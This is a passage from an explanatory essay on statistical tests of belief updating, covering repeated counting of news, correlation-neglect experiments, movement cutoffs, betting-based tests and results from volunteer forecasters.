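The mistake appears when the outcome becomes known. If she is at 90% but the event is only 75% likely, her last step is 10 points up three times in four and 90 points down one time in four. That step adds 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21 to her movement on average. Her expected total movement is 0.37, compared with 0.25 for a rational forecaster, so her normalised excess movement is 1.48 (own arithmetic).

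Underreaction can hide repeated counting. A forecaster who gives every report half the weight it deserves, but counts this result twice, ends up at exactly the right probability. Such offsetting errors may not be rare, since Augenblick and colleagues found that people underreact both to strong signals and to the number of signals they receive.

### The same report coming back later

Reports about AI more often reappear over weeks or months, so the most important case here is a forecaster who sees the same evidence again later and updates as if it were new.

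Suppose the forecaster starts at 50%, receives one signal that is right 75% of the time, and learns nothing else, but counts the signal again each time she encounters it. If it favors the event, her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, then 9:1, then 27:1, and her probability rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96.4%. An unfavorable signal lowers her probability by the same amounts. The table shows the test results by the number of times she counts the signal (own calculations).

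| Times counted | Belief stream | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess while open | Expected total movement once the outcome is known | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 75% | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50, 75, 90% | 0.085 | 0.160 | −0.075 | 0.295 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 50, 75, 90, 96.4% | 0.089 | 0.216 | −0.126 | 0.323 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 50, 75, 90, 96.4, 98.8% | 0.090 | 0.238 | −0.148 | 0.334 | 1.33 |

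While the question is open, the test shows too little movement. A forecaster who has counted one signal three times has moved 0.089 and reduced her uncertainty by 0.216. The usual interpretation would be that she updated too slowly, when she should have stopped at 75%.

The one-step formula shows why excess movement is negative here. The step from 50% adds nothing, the step from 75% to 90% adds (1 − 1.5) × 0.15 = −0.075, and the step from 90% to 96.4% adds −0.8 × 0.064 = −0.051. Repeated counting violates the martingale property, because when she is at 75% and about to count the same news again, her next step is certain to be upward. But this drift is away from 50%, so it appears in the test as too little movement.

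Once the outcome is known, the sign reverses. She is at 96.4% for an event that is 75% likely, so one time in four her probability falls from there to zero. Those falls bring her expected total movement to 0.323, compared with 0.25 for a rational forecaster, which gives a normalised value of 1.29. Counting the signal many more times adds little because her probability can't rise above 100%, and the normalised value never exceeds about 1.36.

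Confirmation bias affects measured movement in almost the same way as repeated counting. A forecaster with α = 2 who is at 75% and receives a worthless signal squares her odds from 3:1 to 9:1 and goes to 90%, just as if she had counted her earlier evidence again. Augenblick and Rabin found that people with strong confirmation bias also move too little while the truth stays hidden and too much once they learn it, because they are often nearly certain of the wrong answer. With mild confirmation bias, movement stays too low even after the truth is revealed. In their simulations, which end with the truth, an α of 1.25 still gives only 0.90.

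*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* notes that a person with correlation neglect reaches the same belief whatever order her signals come in. But her movement depends on how they are spaced. If the three reports in the example arrive together, she goes from 50% to 96.4% in one step, and her expected total movement by the time the outcome is known is 0.449, or 1.80 when normalised. If they arrive on three separate dates, the normalised figure is 1.29. It is 1.80 again if they arrive separately but she publishes only her first and last numbers. The record from the open period then has an excess of exactly zero and no longer shows the sign of sluggishness (own calculations).

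A rational forecaster can also produce the stream 50, 75, 90, 96.4% if she receives three independent signals, each right 75% of the time, that all favor the event. Three such signals all point the same way 44% of the time, whereas someone who counts a single signal three times always produces this stream or its mirror image. The stream is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely under repeated counting as under rational updating on three independent signals (own arithmetic).

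### Starting from a low probability

The result is different for forecasters who start well below 50%, as many people who publish a probability of AI catastrophe do. Suppose a forecaster correctly starts at 10% and receives the same kind of signal, which is right 75% of the time. The signal favors the event 30% of the time, and counting it three times then moves her from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. The other 70% of the time, counting the unfavorable signal three times moves her to 3.6%, then 1.2%, then 0.4%.

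Her first step is correct in both cases, so its average excess is zero. After a favorable signal, the repeated step from 25% to 50% adds 0.125 and the one from 50% to 75% adds nothing. After an unfavorable signal, the repeats subtract only 0.030, because her forecast is already close to zero and her steps are small. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an average excess of about 0.017 while the question is still open (own calculations).

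The excess is much larger when the question resolves. Her expected total movement is about 0.204, compared with 0.09 for a rational forecaster who starts at 10%, which gives a normalised value of 2.26. The same habit gave 1.29 from a start of 50%.

Repeated counting can therefore show up as excess movement on an open question when a forecaster starts with a low probability and the same alarming news keeps returning. But a rational forecaster can have the same record. If three independent signals all favor the event, she also goes from 10% to 25%, 50% and 75%, and her excess is also 0.245. This happens about 6% of the time, while someone who counts one signal three times produces the same record 30% of the time. The record favors repeated counting by a ratio of about 5, which is more than in the previous example, but rational updating remains a plausible explanation.

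### When the forecaster notices, or the news changes

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, reads two reports together and moves to 90%. A month later she realises that both rest on the same result and moves back to 75%, where one report should have left her. Her movement is 0.4² + 0.15² = 0.1825. Her uncertainty has fallen by 0.0625, from 0.25 to 0.1875, so her excess movement is +0.12 (own calculation).

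The whole excess comes from the step back from 0.90 to 0.75, since (1 − 1.8) × (0.75 − 0.90) = 0.12. If she had never noticed the repeated counting, her expected total movement by resolution would have been 0.37 against a rational 0.25, so her excess would also have been 0.12 on average. The correction produces that excess with certainty, and before the outcome is known. Her expected excess from then on is zero, because she is rational again.

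On an open question, a forecaster who catches her own mistake looks worse than one who never does. If she moved from 50% to 90% in one step and stayed there, her excess would be zero. If she counted the reports a week apart and stayed at 90%, her excess would be −0.075, and she would look slow to update. If she counted them a week apart and then corrected herself, her forecasts would be 50, 75, 90 and 75%, and her excess would be +0.045.

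People may not correct themselves fully. Augenblick and colleagues cite an experiment by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis in which people underreacted to strong signals and underreacted even more to retractions of those signals. They also cite work by Bhuller and Sigstad that found an overreaction to retractions of a kind of information that may count as weak. A forecaster who goes only halfway back, from 90% to 82.5%, halves her excess movement to 0.06.

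A martingale test that multiplies each change by the previous one is probably more powerful against an overreaction that the person soon corrects, as Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge. For the stream 50, 90, 75%, the product is 0.40 × (−0.15) = −0.06. For the uncorrected stream 50, 75, 90, 96.4%, the products sum to +0.047. Repeated counting therefore appears first as a run in one direction and later, once the forecaster corrects it, as a reversal.

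Contrary news has a similar effect to a correction. Suppose our forecaster has moved from 50% to 96.4% by counting a favorable signal three times. She then receives an equally strong, independent signal against the event, counts it three times too, and goes back through 90% and 75% to 50%. Her total movement is 0.178, with no uncertainty reduction. A rational forecaster who counted each signal once would go from 50% to 75% and back, with movement of 0.125. Most of the excess therefore comes from the signals' opposite directions, and only 0.053 comes from counting them repeatedly (own calculations).

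The average excess across agreeing and disagreeing signals again depends on timing. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, receives two independent signals, and counts each one twice. If she counts each signal both times in a single revision, her average excess after both signals is +0.076. If the repeats come as separate revisions, it is −0.029, because the signals agree five times in eight and the negative excess when they agree then outweighs the positive excess when they disagree.

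If a forecaster starts near 50%, counting the same news each time it returns pushes an open record above the rational benchmark only when she corrects herself or later news contradicts her. Otherwise, the same error makes her look too slow to change her mind. A low or negative excess therefore doesn't rule out repeated counting. A high excess can also come from overreaction to a single report or from base-rate neglect, so it isn't proof of repeated counting.

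### Experiments on shared sources

The calculations describe what the record would look like if people made this error. The most direct evidence that they do comes from Enke and Zimmermann, whose participants estimated an unknown number from four computer signals, one of which reappeared inside every other message. They measured each participant's naivety on a scale from 0, for someone who removes the repetition completely, to 1, for someone who simply averages the messages. With naivety χ, the participant's estimate is

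rational estimate + (3/8) × χ × (shared signal − average of the other three signals).

Median naivety was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the four signals separately. Each signal should get a weight of 25%, but a person with a naivety of 0.68 gives the shared signal about 50% (own arithmetic), so the typical participant who saw overlapping messages counted it roughly twice.

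The two groups' estimates differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, and each time the estimates of people who saw overlapping messages were shifted toward the shared signal. In one task, the shared signal was 2,543 and the average of all four signals was 7,232. People who saw the signals separately gave a median answer of 7,232, and people who saw overlapping messages gave 6,200. The mistake cost participants about €2.70 each, nearly half of what they earned on average for accuracy.

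Carelessness doesn't seem to explain correlation neglect. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payment for accuracy, people spent longer on the tasks, but median naivety hardly changed, at 0.65. People with better school grades and higher scores on a reasoning test made the error less often. Participants received no feedback during the ten tasks, and their performance didn't improve. Performance also improved little in a separate experiment where participants traded assets and learned the true value after each round. Prices in that market were too high or too low in the direction that correlation neglect predicts.

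Participants differed widely, and the sizes of the two groups depend on how one sorts them. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with two types of people, which placed about 17% close to the correct method and 83% in a group with an average naivety of 0.79. Answers within the larger group still varied a lot.

Enke and Zimmermann tested one variation that is directly relevant to repeated news. They kept the underlying information to two signals, which people normally handled without error, but repackaged it into more messages. Naivety rose by about 0.34 on average, even though participants could still solve the problem with the same arithmetic or by copying one of the messages. Reminding people to think about what the messengers were doing removed most of the error.

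The results also hold in a setting closer to real news. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast of economic growth and published its own forecast at the same time. People who read newspaper reports of both forecasts formed beliefs that again pointed to correlation neglect.

These experiments are strong evidence for repeated counting when messages arrive together, but weaker evidence for repeated counting over time. Participants saw all the messages at once and gave one estimate per task, so nobody produced a belief stream. A forecaster who meets a result again after three months may have forgotten where she first read about it, so the overlap could be harder to notice than in the laboratory. But she may also know the field well enough to recognise the result immediately, whereas Enke and Zimmermann's participants were mostly students estimating numbers of no interest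 to them.

The naive participants are also right on average, because the shared signal is as likely to be too high as too low, but their estimates move too far in both directions. A test based on movement might therefore detect their error, while a check for average bias would not.

No independent team seems to have rerun the original design. Enke and Zimmermann reran it themselves with 96 new participants, an explicit starting distribution for the unknown number, and one more messenger. They report a smaller effect, with a median naivety of 0.39 against 0.00 and significant differences in seven of ten tasks.

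Newer experiments with other designs have found similar results. In *Belief formation under signal correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2024) gave participants correlated signals about a random quantity and found that they consistently neglected the correlation. Participants also misjudged how variable the signals were, and the two errors together led them to overvalue strongly correlated signals.

*Motivated mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2024) came closest to testing the case where the same report comes back. Participants received signals that might be repeats, either about their own result on an IQ test or about something that did not concern them. They generally underestimated how much more likely two identical signals are to be repeats. When the signals concerned their own intelligence, they were more inclined to overlook repetition in good news than in bad. Bolte and Fan found that this asymmetry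 was too small to make participants' final beliefs about their own scores significantly lopsided.

Enke and Zimmermann list several studies of social learning whose results fit correlation neglect less well, including work by Corazzini, by Möbius and by Weizsäcker and their co-authors.

AI systems may add a new source of overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own information with an AI system's estimate as if the two were independent. If they partly rest on the same information, she counts the shared part twice and overestimates how much the AI's estimate adds. If they don't overlap, her assumption is correct. The model is theoretical, and the paper cites earlier experiments as evidence that people combine information this way. A forecaster who reads the week's AI news and then asks a language model for its probability could make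 the same mistake, and her published record would contain only the new number.

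## How much movement in a single record is too much

A rational forecaster's belief movement equals their uncertainty reduction only on average, so judging a single record requires knowing how much movement such a forecaster could plausibly show by luck.

### What a rejection means when the event happens only once

A statistical test calculates how often a hypothesis, called the null hypothesis, would produce data at least as extreme as the observed data. If that frequency is below a chosen significance level, usually 5%, the tester rejects the hypothesis. For a coin, the frequency is over repeated tosses. Augenblick and Rabin set up their test similarly, with a starting probability that matches the objective chance of the event. Nobody knows the objective chance of an AI catastrophe, and it isn't clear that such a chance exists.

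For a one-off event, the null hypothesis can instead be about the forecaster's own beliefs. Under this hypothesis, she has one consistent set of probabilities, covering the event and everything she might learn about it, and each number she publishes follows from those probabilities and the news so far by Bayes' rule. The martingale property then holds under her own probabilities. If a theorem gives a rational forecaster at most a 5% chance of moving more than a certain amount, then a coherent forecaster's probabilities on the day she published her first number must have implied at most a 5% chance that she would move more than that, even if she never thought about it.

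A rejection at the 5% level means that the forecaster has seen something she herself considered at most 5% likely, as if she had given a candidate a 5% chance and he had won. She may have been unlucky, she may have strayed from Bayes' rule, or she may have applied it correctly but with mistaken beliefs about the news, such as the belief that several reports are independent when they aren't.

Repeated counting is often a mistake of that last kind, which limits what any such test can do. In an earlier example, a forecaster counted one signal three times and went from 50% to 96.4%. She thought she had seen three independent signals, and she would have given three such signals a 44% chance of agreeing. Her mistake guaranteed that they would agree, but agreement was not unusual by her own probabilities, so a tester has no grounds for rejecting her record.

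### A ceiling on total movement

The simplest limit uses two facts about total movement: it can't be negative, and its expected value is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. Take a forecaster who starts at 50%, so that her expected total is 0.25. If she had more than a 5% chance of moving 5 or more, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the average, and the remaining cases could not pull it back down. Her chance is therefore at most 5%. In general,

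cutoff = initial uncertainty ÷ significance level.

This is Markov's inequality, a standard result about quantities that can't be negative. Because total movement never falls, the cutoff also works while a question is open, and a tester can apply it after every revision without raising the risk of a false alarm.

A total movement of 5 is very large. After a first step from 50% to 20%, a forecaster would have to move between 20% and 80% fourteen times, counting each direction separately, to reach it (own arithmetic).

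Augenblick and Rabin lowered the cutoff by limiting how widely total movement can vary. Write u for initial uncertainty. The square of total movement splits into two parts. One is the sum of the squares of the individual steps' movements. Each step's movement is at most 1, so squaring it can't make it larger, and this part averages at most u. The other part is twice the sum of each step's movement multiplied by all the movement that comes after it. After any step, the expected remaining movement equals her uncertainty at that point, which is never more than 0.25, so this part averages at most 2 × 0.25 × u = u/2. The average square is therefore at most 1.5u, and the variance is at most u(1.5 − u). Another standard inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's, turns a mean and a variance into a cutoff:

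u + √(u(1.5 − u)) × √((1 − δ)/δ),

where δ is the significance level. At 5%, the last factor is about 4.36. In the table, the rows for 20% and 5% are own arithmetic.

| Starting probability | Initial uncertainty | Simple 5% cutoff | Cutoff using the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 5 | 2.69 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 3.2 | 2.18 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

For starting probabilities below about 8%, the simple cutoff is the lower of the two. At 5% there is little room to improve on it, because a rational forecaster who learns the answer all at once jumps from 5% to 100% one time in twenty, and that jump alone is a movement of 0.90 (own arithmetic).

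For a start of 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's longer proof lowers the cutoff to 2.065, and they explain its logic with a simpler version that gives 4. A single step adds at most 1 to movement, so anyone whose movement ends above 4 must at some point have had a total between 2 and 3, with at least 1 still to come. Movement averages 0.25 over the whole record, so at most one in eight people reach a total of 2. From that point their expected remaining movement is at most 0.25, so at most one in four of them go on to add 1 or more. The chance of passing 4 is therefore at most 1/32, or about 3% (own arithmetic).

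Based on numerical work, they suspect that the true cutoff is about 1.31, but they have not proved it. Even 2.065 is far below the cutoffs implied by older theorems about martingales, which are 3,600 from Burkholder (1973) and 1,087 from Cox (1982). Those cutoffs are so much higher because the theorems don't use the fact that a probability stays between 0 and 1.

All of these cutoffs allow for the worst possible pattern of news, but ordinary news produces much less movement. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of a forecaster who starts at 50% and receives many signals, each right 75% of the time, only 5% of records had movement above about 0.65, and 0.2% reached 1.31. A movement of 1 would therefore look very odd to someone who knew that her news came in this form, though an outsider who knows nothing about her news can't rule out that she updated correctly.

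### Why one quiet record proves nothing

There is no matching lower limit on movement in a single record. The politician in the earlier example has a 50% chance of reaching election day without a gaffe. If the campaign lasts 100 days and he makes no gaffe, the observer's total movement is about 0.0026, roughly a hundredth of the 0.25 she expected (own arithmetic). The total would be smaller in a longer campaign.

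The observer has made no mistake, yet she has a 50% chance of a record like this. However low a tester sets the threshold, a rational forecaster could fall below it half the time, so the tester can't claim that such a record is rare.

Augenblick and Rabin proved the same for every starting probability p. The chance of almost no movement can come arbitrarily close to p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. For someone who starts at 10%, that is 90%. She might be waiting for a catastrophe that would come without warning. Each quiet year then lowers her probability slightly, and nine times out of ten it drifts down to zero without a surprise. A stubborn forecaster who ignored all contrary evidence on her way down could leave the same record.

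### Betting against the forecaster

The cutoffs depend only on the starting probability and apply only to the total movement. A tester can learn more from a short record by following it step by step and betting against it.

The method comes from the statistician Glenn Shafer, whose *Testing by betting* (2021) proposes that anyone who doubts a set of probabilities should bet at the prices they imply and report how much the money grew. His example is a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, what to forecast. The doubter starts with $1, buys some payoff each day at the value the forecaster puts on it, and never risks more than he has. If he has $1,000 after a year or two, he has convincing evidence against the forecaster. The money can be imaginary. Shafer likes the language of bets partly because it reminds people that an unlikely bet can win by luck.

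Excess movement lends itself to such a bet (own application of his method). By the forecaster's own reckoning, the excess of a step from p to q, (1 − 2p) × (q − p), has an expected value of zero, so she should regard a bet that pays out in proportion to it as fair. The tester starts with $1, chooses a fixed stake, and after each revision multiplies his money by

1 + stake × excess of that step.

His money must never go below zero, which limits the stake. If her probability p is below 50%, his worst case is that she drops straight to 0%, which gives an excess of −p(1 − 2p). That is most negative at p = 25%, where it equals −0.25 × 0.5 = −1/8. Above 50%, his worst case is a jump to 100%, and by symmetry the lowest excess is again −1/8, at p = 75%. The excess of one step is therefore never below −1/8, so any fixed stake up to 8 is safe.

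If the forecaster is rational, the multiplier has an expected value of 1 at every step, so the tester's money is itself a martingale that starts at $1 and can't be negative. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys a branch of statistics built on such processes. The key result is Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of bets. In the wording of *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025), the odds of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets are no better than 50/50. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, so reaching $20 is significant at the 5% level. Because the bound covers the whole sequence, the tester can check the total after each revision and stop whenever he likes.

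Most readers would call a forecaster erratic if she published 10%, 50%, 20%, 60% and then 30% for the same event. Her movement is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.50. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.21, so her excess movement is 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62. The bets turn out as follows (own calculations).

| Step | Excess | Multiplier, stake 4 | Multiplier, stake 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 50% | 0.32 | 2.28 | 3.56 |
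| 50% → 20% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% → 60% | 0.24 | 1.96 | 2.92 |
| 60% → 30% | 0.06 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
| Whole record | 0.62 | 5.5 | 15.4 |

The tester's money doesn't reach 20 with either stake, so neither stake rejects even this record. Her movement of 0.50 is also far below the cutoff of 1.64 for a forecaster who starts at 10%. With a stake of 8, though, a move to 40% in her next forecast would raise the tester's money to 20.3, enough to reject, while a move to 20% would lower it to 10.5.

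A result below 20 can still be evidence. Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. He also shows that this multiple is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the record is under a rival hypothesis than under the forecaster's own probabilities. The choice of bet determines the rival hypothesis. In this test, the rival is a forecaster who drifts toward 50%, and a larger stake means a stronger drift. Suppose a rational forecaster at 20% is equally likely to move up or down ten points. A stake of 4 amounts to betting that her chance of moving up is 62%, and a stake of 8 that it is 74% (own arithmetic).

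Here is how the same bets do on records from earlier in the discussion (own calculations).

| Record | Excess movement | Winnings, stake 4 | Winnings, stake 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 54, 78, 44% (Abigail) | 0.23 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 5, 10, 20, 40% (steady alarm) | 0.245 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 10, 25, 50, 75% (one signal counted three times) | 0.245 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 50, 75, 90, 96.4% (one signal counted three times) | −0.126 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

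The test barely detects repeated counting in a single short record. If the forecaster starts at 10%, the tester roughly doubles or quadruples his money, which is weak evidence. If the forecaster starts at 50%, the tester loses most of his money at the higher stake.

The bets detect excess movement much sooner than the cutoffs when a record consists of many small reversals. Suppose a forecaster starts at 40% and goes back and forth between 40% and 60%, adding 0.04 of movement each time. She reaches the simple cutoff of 4.8 after 120 swings and the variance formula's cutoff of 2.64 after 66. A tester with a stake of 8 multiplies his money by 1.32 at each swing and has more than 20 times his starting money after 11 swings. With a stake of 4, he needs 21 swings (own arithmetic).

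The difference comes from reinvesting. The simple cutoff is also a bet, in which the tester spends $1 on a share of the forecaster's total movement at its expected price and then waits. At any moment his holding is worth 1 + excess movement ÷ initial uncertainty, which for the erratic record is 1 + 0.62/0.09 = 7.9 (own arithmetic). His gains from one swing never increase his bet on the next, whereas a tester with a fixed stake bets in proportion to what he has, so his gains compound.

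The tester could also bet on too little movement by using a negative stake. He then loses money when the excess is positive. The excess of one step can be almost 1, as when a forecaster near 0% jumps to 100%, so he can safely stake no more than 1 in this direction. Since a single record's total excess is never below −0.25, he can never turn his $1 into more than about $1.28 on one question (own calculation).

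### Why the tester must fix the stake beforehand

Shafer insists that the doubter declare his bet before the outcome is known. A bet chosen afterward proves nothing, because anyone with hindsight can make money on any record that moves. Someone who knew the erratic forecaster's four moves in advance could have bet everything on each in turn, multiplying his money by 5, 1.6, 3 and 1.75, for a total of 42. The same strategy gives 5.7 on Abigail's record, and more than 1 on the record of any rational forecaster who ever changed her mind (own arithmetic).

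Choosing only the stake after seeing the record is a milder form of the same cheating. On the erratic record, a tester who tried both stakes and reported the better result would have claimed 15.4 instead of 5.5. For a rational forecaster, the chance that the result ever reaches 20 is at most 5% with one stake declared in advance, but the chance that at least one of several stakes reaches 20 can be higher.

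The tester doesn't have to keep the stake constant, however. Ramdas and colleagues allow each bet to depend on everything that has happened before it. He only has to settle his rule in advance and base it on past forecasts alone. For example, he could put all his money on a rise whenever she is below 50%, put it all on a fall whenever she is above, and sit out at exactly 50%. On the erratic record this earns 5 × 3 × 1.75 ≈ 26, which is significant at the 5% level. So the record survives the test for a fixed stake of up to 8, but not for every legitimate bet.

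A tester could reject her with the all-in rule only if he had announced it before her second forecast. He would have had reasons to avoid it, since no rule is best for every record. The all-in rule loses everything the first time a forecaster below 50% drops to zero, and on Abigail's record it earns only 1.9, less than either fixed stake (own arithmetic).

Published forecasts are harder to test because the tester has often already seen the record. He can choose the stake using a general argument that ignores the record, or he can split his dollar. If he puts 50 cents on each stake, he ends with the average of the two results, about $10.50 on the erratic record. The split is fair because an average of fair bets is fair. Ramdas and colleagues call the general version the method of mixtures.

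Choosing whom to test needs the same care. Suppose a tester looks through the records of twenty forecasters and reports only the most extreme. Even if all twenty are rational, he can expect up to one of them to reach 20. He should treat his dollar as split among all twenty, so the most extreme record has to reach 400 on its own (own arithmetic). Anyone who picks out a public figure because her probability of doom seems to swing widely has made the same kind of selection, usually without counting how many others he passed over.

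A threshold of 20 is somewhat too strict for a short record. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains why it is conservative when the number of steps is finite, and shows that a tester who commits to a maximum number of steps can sometimes use a lower threshold. To do so, he has to compute certain terms under the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis covers rational forecasters who receive any kind of news, so he would first have to assume something about how the forecaster's news arrives.

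### Many questions answered by one forecaster

The test becomes more informative if the forecaster has answered many questions. Augenblick and Rabin first show this with the same worst-case methods they use for one record. Over 200 independent questions that all start at 50% and all resolve, a rational forecaster's total movement has an expected value of 50 and lies between 14.6 and 85.4 with at least 95% probability. With 20 questions, the upper limit is 16.2 and there is no lower limit. A lower limit appears only above 100 questions (own arithmetic), so a tester needs many resolved questions to catch a forecaster who moves too little.

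Their main test gives up the worst-case guarantee in return for more power. The tester takes every single revision on every question, calculates its excess, and asks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain:

Z = √n × average excess ÷ standard deviation of the excess,

where n is the number of revisions. If the forecaster is rational and the sample is large enough, Z follows the normal, bell-shaped curve, so a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. The questions don't have to resolve, and they can start from different probabilities. They should be independent, which questions about AI seldom are. One impressive model can move a forecaster's answers on AGI, unemployment and catastrophe in the same week, and ten such questions then hold much less information than ten unrelated ones.

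Whether a sample is large enough depends on more than the number of revisions. In the politician's clean 100-day campaign, the observer makes a hundred revisions. The first starts at 50%, and every later one has a slightly negative excess. The formula gives a Z of about −13 (own calculation), so a tester who used it would be practically certain that she updates badly. He would reach this verdict in half of all campaigns, although she is perfectly rational. Her hundred revisions provide very little evidence because each one is tiny.

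Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement across all questions is at least 3. They chose this minimum after simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of rational updates and counting how often the test wrongly rejected them. The false rejection rate stayed below 10% in 97% of the mixtures with a minimum of 3, compared with 73% with a minimum of 0.5. They call the choice arbitrary. The test still rejected some extreme mixtures too often even when total movement was above 5.

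A forecaster whose questions all resolve needs about 12 of them to reach a total of 3 if she starts at 50% on each, 34 if she starts at 10%, and 64 if she starts at 5% (own arithmetic). The erratic record, with a movement of 0.50 in four steps, falls well short of that total. A tester who applied the formula anyway would get Z = 2.4 and call it significant, although fixed-stake bets on the same four steps do not give a significant result (own calculation).

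To find out how often the means test catches real errors, Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known biases. Each forecaster started every question at 50% and received up to 100 signals per question, which were right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of simulations in which the test rejected the forecaster at the 5% level.

| Forecaster | 10 questions | 30 questions | 100 questions |
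|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Overreaction (β = 1.2) | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Underreaction (β = 0.85) | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Base-rate neglect (α = 0.95) | 9% | 25% | 70% |
| Confirmation bias (α = 1.2) | 38% | 76% | 100% |
| Rational updating, wrong start (60%) | 5% | 5% | 6% |

An overreactor with β = 1.2 treats a likelihood ratio of 3 as about 3.7. With ten questions, the test flags her 10% of the time, compared with about 6% for a rational forecaster, so a rejection is weak evidence that she overreacts and a pass is even weaker evidence that she doesn't. Extrapolation from the simulated rates suggests that a tester would need about 150 questions to flag her 80% of the time (own estimate).

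These biases are mild. Augenblick and Rabin chose them because with larger ones, such as β = 1.5, nearly all the tests they compared rejected nearly every time. Someone who counted every report twice at once would have a β of 2, which would be easy to detect in a long record on many independent questions. Double counting would be harder to detect if the forecaster did it with only a few reports or on only one subject.

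Other tests of the martingale property did worse on these biases. A test for a link between each change and the one before it detected the overreactor only 14% of the time with 100 questions. A test for drift in one direction detected her 3% of the time. However, the drift test detected the forecaster who started at 60% when she should have started at 50% in 52% of cases, compared with 6% for the movement test.

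The recommended minimum of 3 for expected total movement can be too low. In the simulations where signals were right 95% of the time, so that one or two signals practically settled each question, the test rejected rational forecasters 35% of the time with 10 questions and 15% of the time with 30. Thirty questions that start at 50% have an expected total movement of 7.5, well above the minimum. If a forecaster's news tends to come in a few decisive pieces, a tester should want considerably more than 3. Noise and rounding in the published numbers can also shift the average a little.

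The betting test extends to many questions and needs no minimum (own construction). The tester carries his money from one revision to the next in order of date, whichever question each concerns. If the forecaster revises several questions on the same day, he divides his money among them. The test remains valid when the questions are related, because a rational forecaster's next change has an expected value of zero given everything she knows, including her answers to the other questions. A tester who multiplies his money by 1.35 on each of ten questions ends with just over 20 times what he started with, although any one of those records would be only weak evidence against the forecaster.

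## What the test has found in people, markets and language models

Augenblick and Rabin ran their means test, which averages the excess movement of every revision, on three large collections of probabilities. These came from volunteers forecasting world events, a program that forecasts baseball games, and a betting market. The figures below are from the 2019 version of their paper.

### Volunteers forecasting world events

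Between 2011 and 2014, researchers recruited several thousand people through the email lists of scientific and professional societies, research centers and alumni associations. They asked these forecasters for probabilities on geopolitical events and encouraged them to update. The forecasters chose their own questions and were paid for taking part, regardless of accuracy. Few went back to enter 0% or 100% once the answer was known, so Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to the end of each person's series of probabilities for an event. The resulting data set has 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 people about 291 events.

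The records were numerous but short. The average person made 119 forecasts on 55 questions, so a typical record had about two forecasts followed by the outcome (own arithmetic).

Excess movement averaged 0.0137 per revision, about four standard errors above zero. Uncertainty fell by 0.0683 per revision, so normalised excess movement was 1.20. Excess movement was positive for 64% of the forecasters. Per question, the average forecaster moved about 0.18, when her gain in certainty justified about 0.15 (own arithmetic).

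Leaving out the final step to the outcome raises the normalised figure to 1.32. This is the better comparison for forecasts about AI, because most of those questions are still open. Without the final step, the excess per revision is smaller, at 0.0098, but the fall in uncertainty shrinks proportionally more, to 0.0311. About three-quarters of the forecasters' total gain in certainty came from learning the outcome (own arithmetic).

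Careless reporting could produce some of this excess. Suppose a forecaster's real probability stays at 50%, but she types 45% one month and 55% the next. Her record then shows movement even though she hasn't changed her mind. In the one-step formula, (1 − 2p) × (q − p), an error e in the starting number p changes the first factor by −2e and the second by −e. Their product therefore contains the term 2e², which can't be negative and so doesn't average out, whereas an error in the new number q does. If the errors have variance σ², each revision adds 2σ² to the expected excess.

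Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would need a standard deviation of about 8 points on average to explain their result, and about 13 points for someone at 50%, since there is less room for error near 0% and 100%. They considered this implausibly high. A person who believes 50% would report a number below 37% or above 63% about a third of the time. Rounding to the nearest ten points gives errors with a standard deviation of only about 3 points, which would explain roughly an eighth of the excess movement (own arithmetic).

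They left out the 2015 data, which contain even more excess movement. The organisers opened the study to the general public that year, and many more people took part sporadically.

### Whether the excess belongs to the person

Volunteers with more excess movement in the first half of the year tended to have more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23. A rational forecaster's excess in one period doesn't predict her excess in the next. The correlation rose to 0.55 when Augenblick and Rabin gave more weight to people who made more forecasts, and to 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average.

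If everyone had the same tendency to move 20% too much, we would learn nothing new about a person from her record. The correlations show that people differ in this tendency and that the differences last for at least half a year, so testing an individual can be informative, although one short record can't separate bad luck from a bad habit.

They also show how many forecasts it takes to see those differences. A correlation of 0.23 means that scores in the first half-year account for about 5% of the variation in the second, so for most people the score is nearly all noise. With a correlation of 0.71, they account for about half (own arithmetic). Even the average volunteer's 55 questions are far fewer than the test needs to detect mild overreaction reliably.

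The lasting difference may come from something other than updating. Someone who always types numbers carelessly, or whose first forecasts are always too extreme, would also have a high excess in both halves of the year. Augenblick and Rabin say the statistic seems to capture a stable individual trait, but they do not identify the trait.

### A baseball algorithm and a betting market

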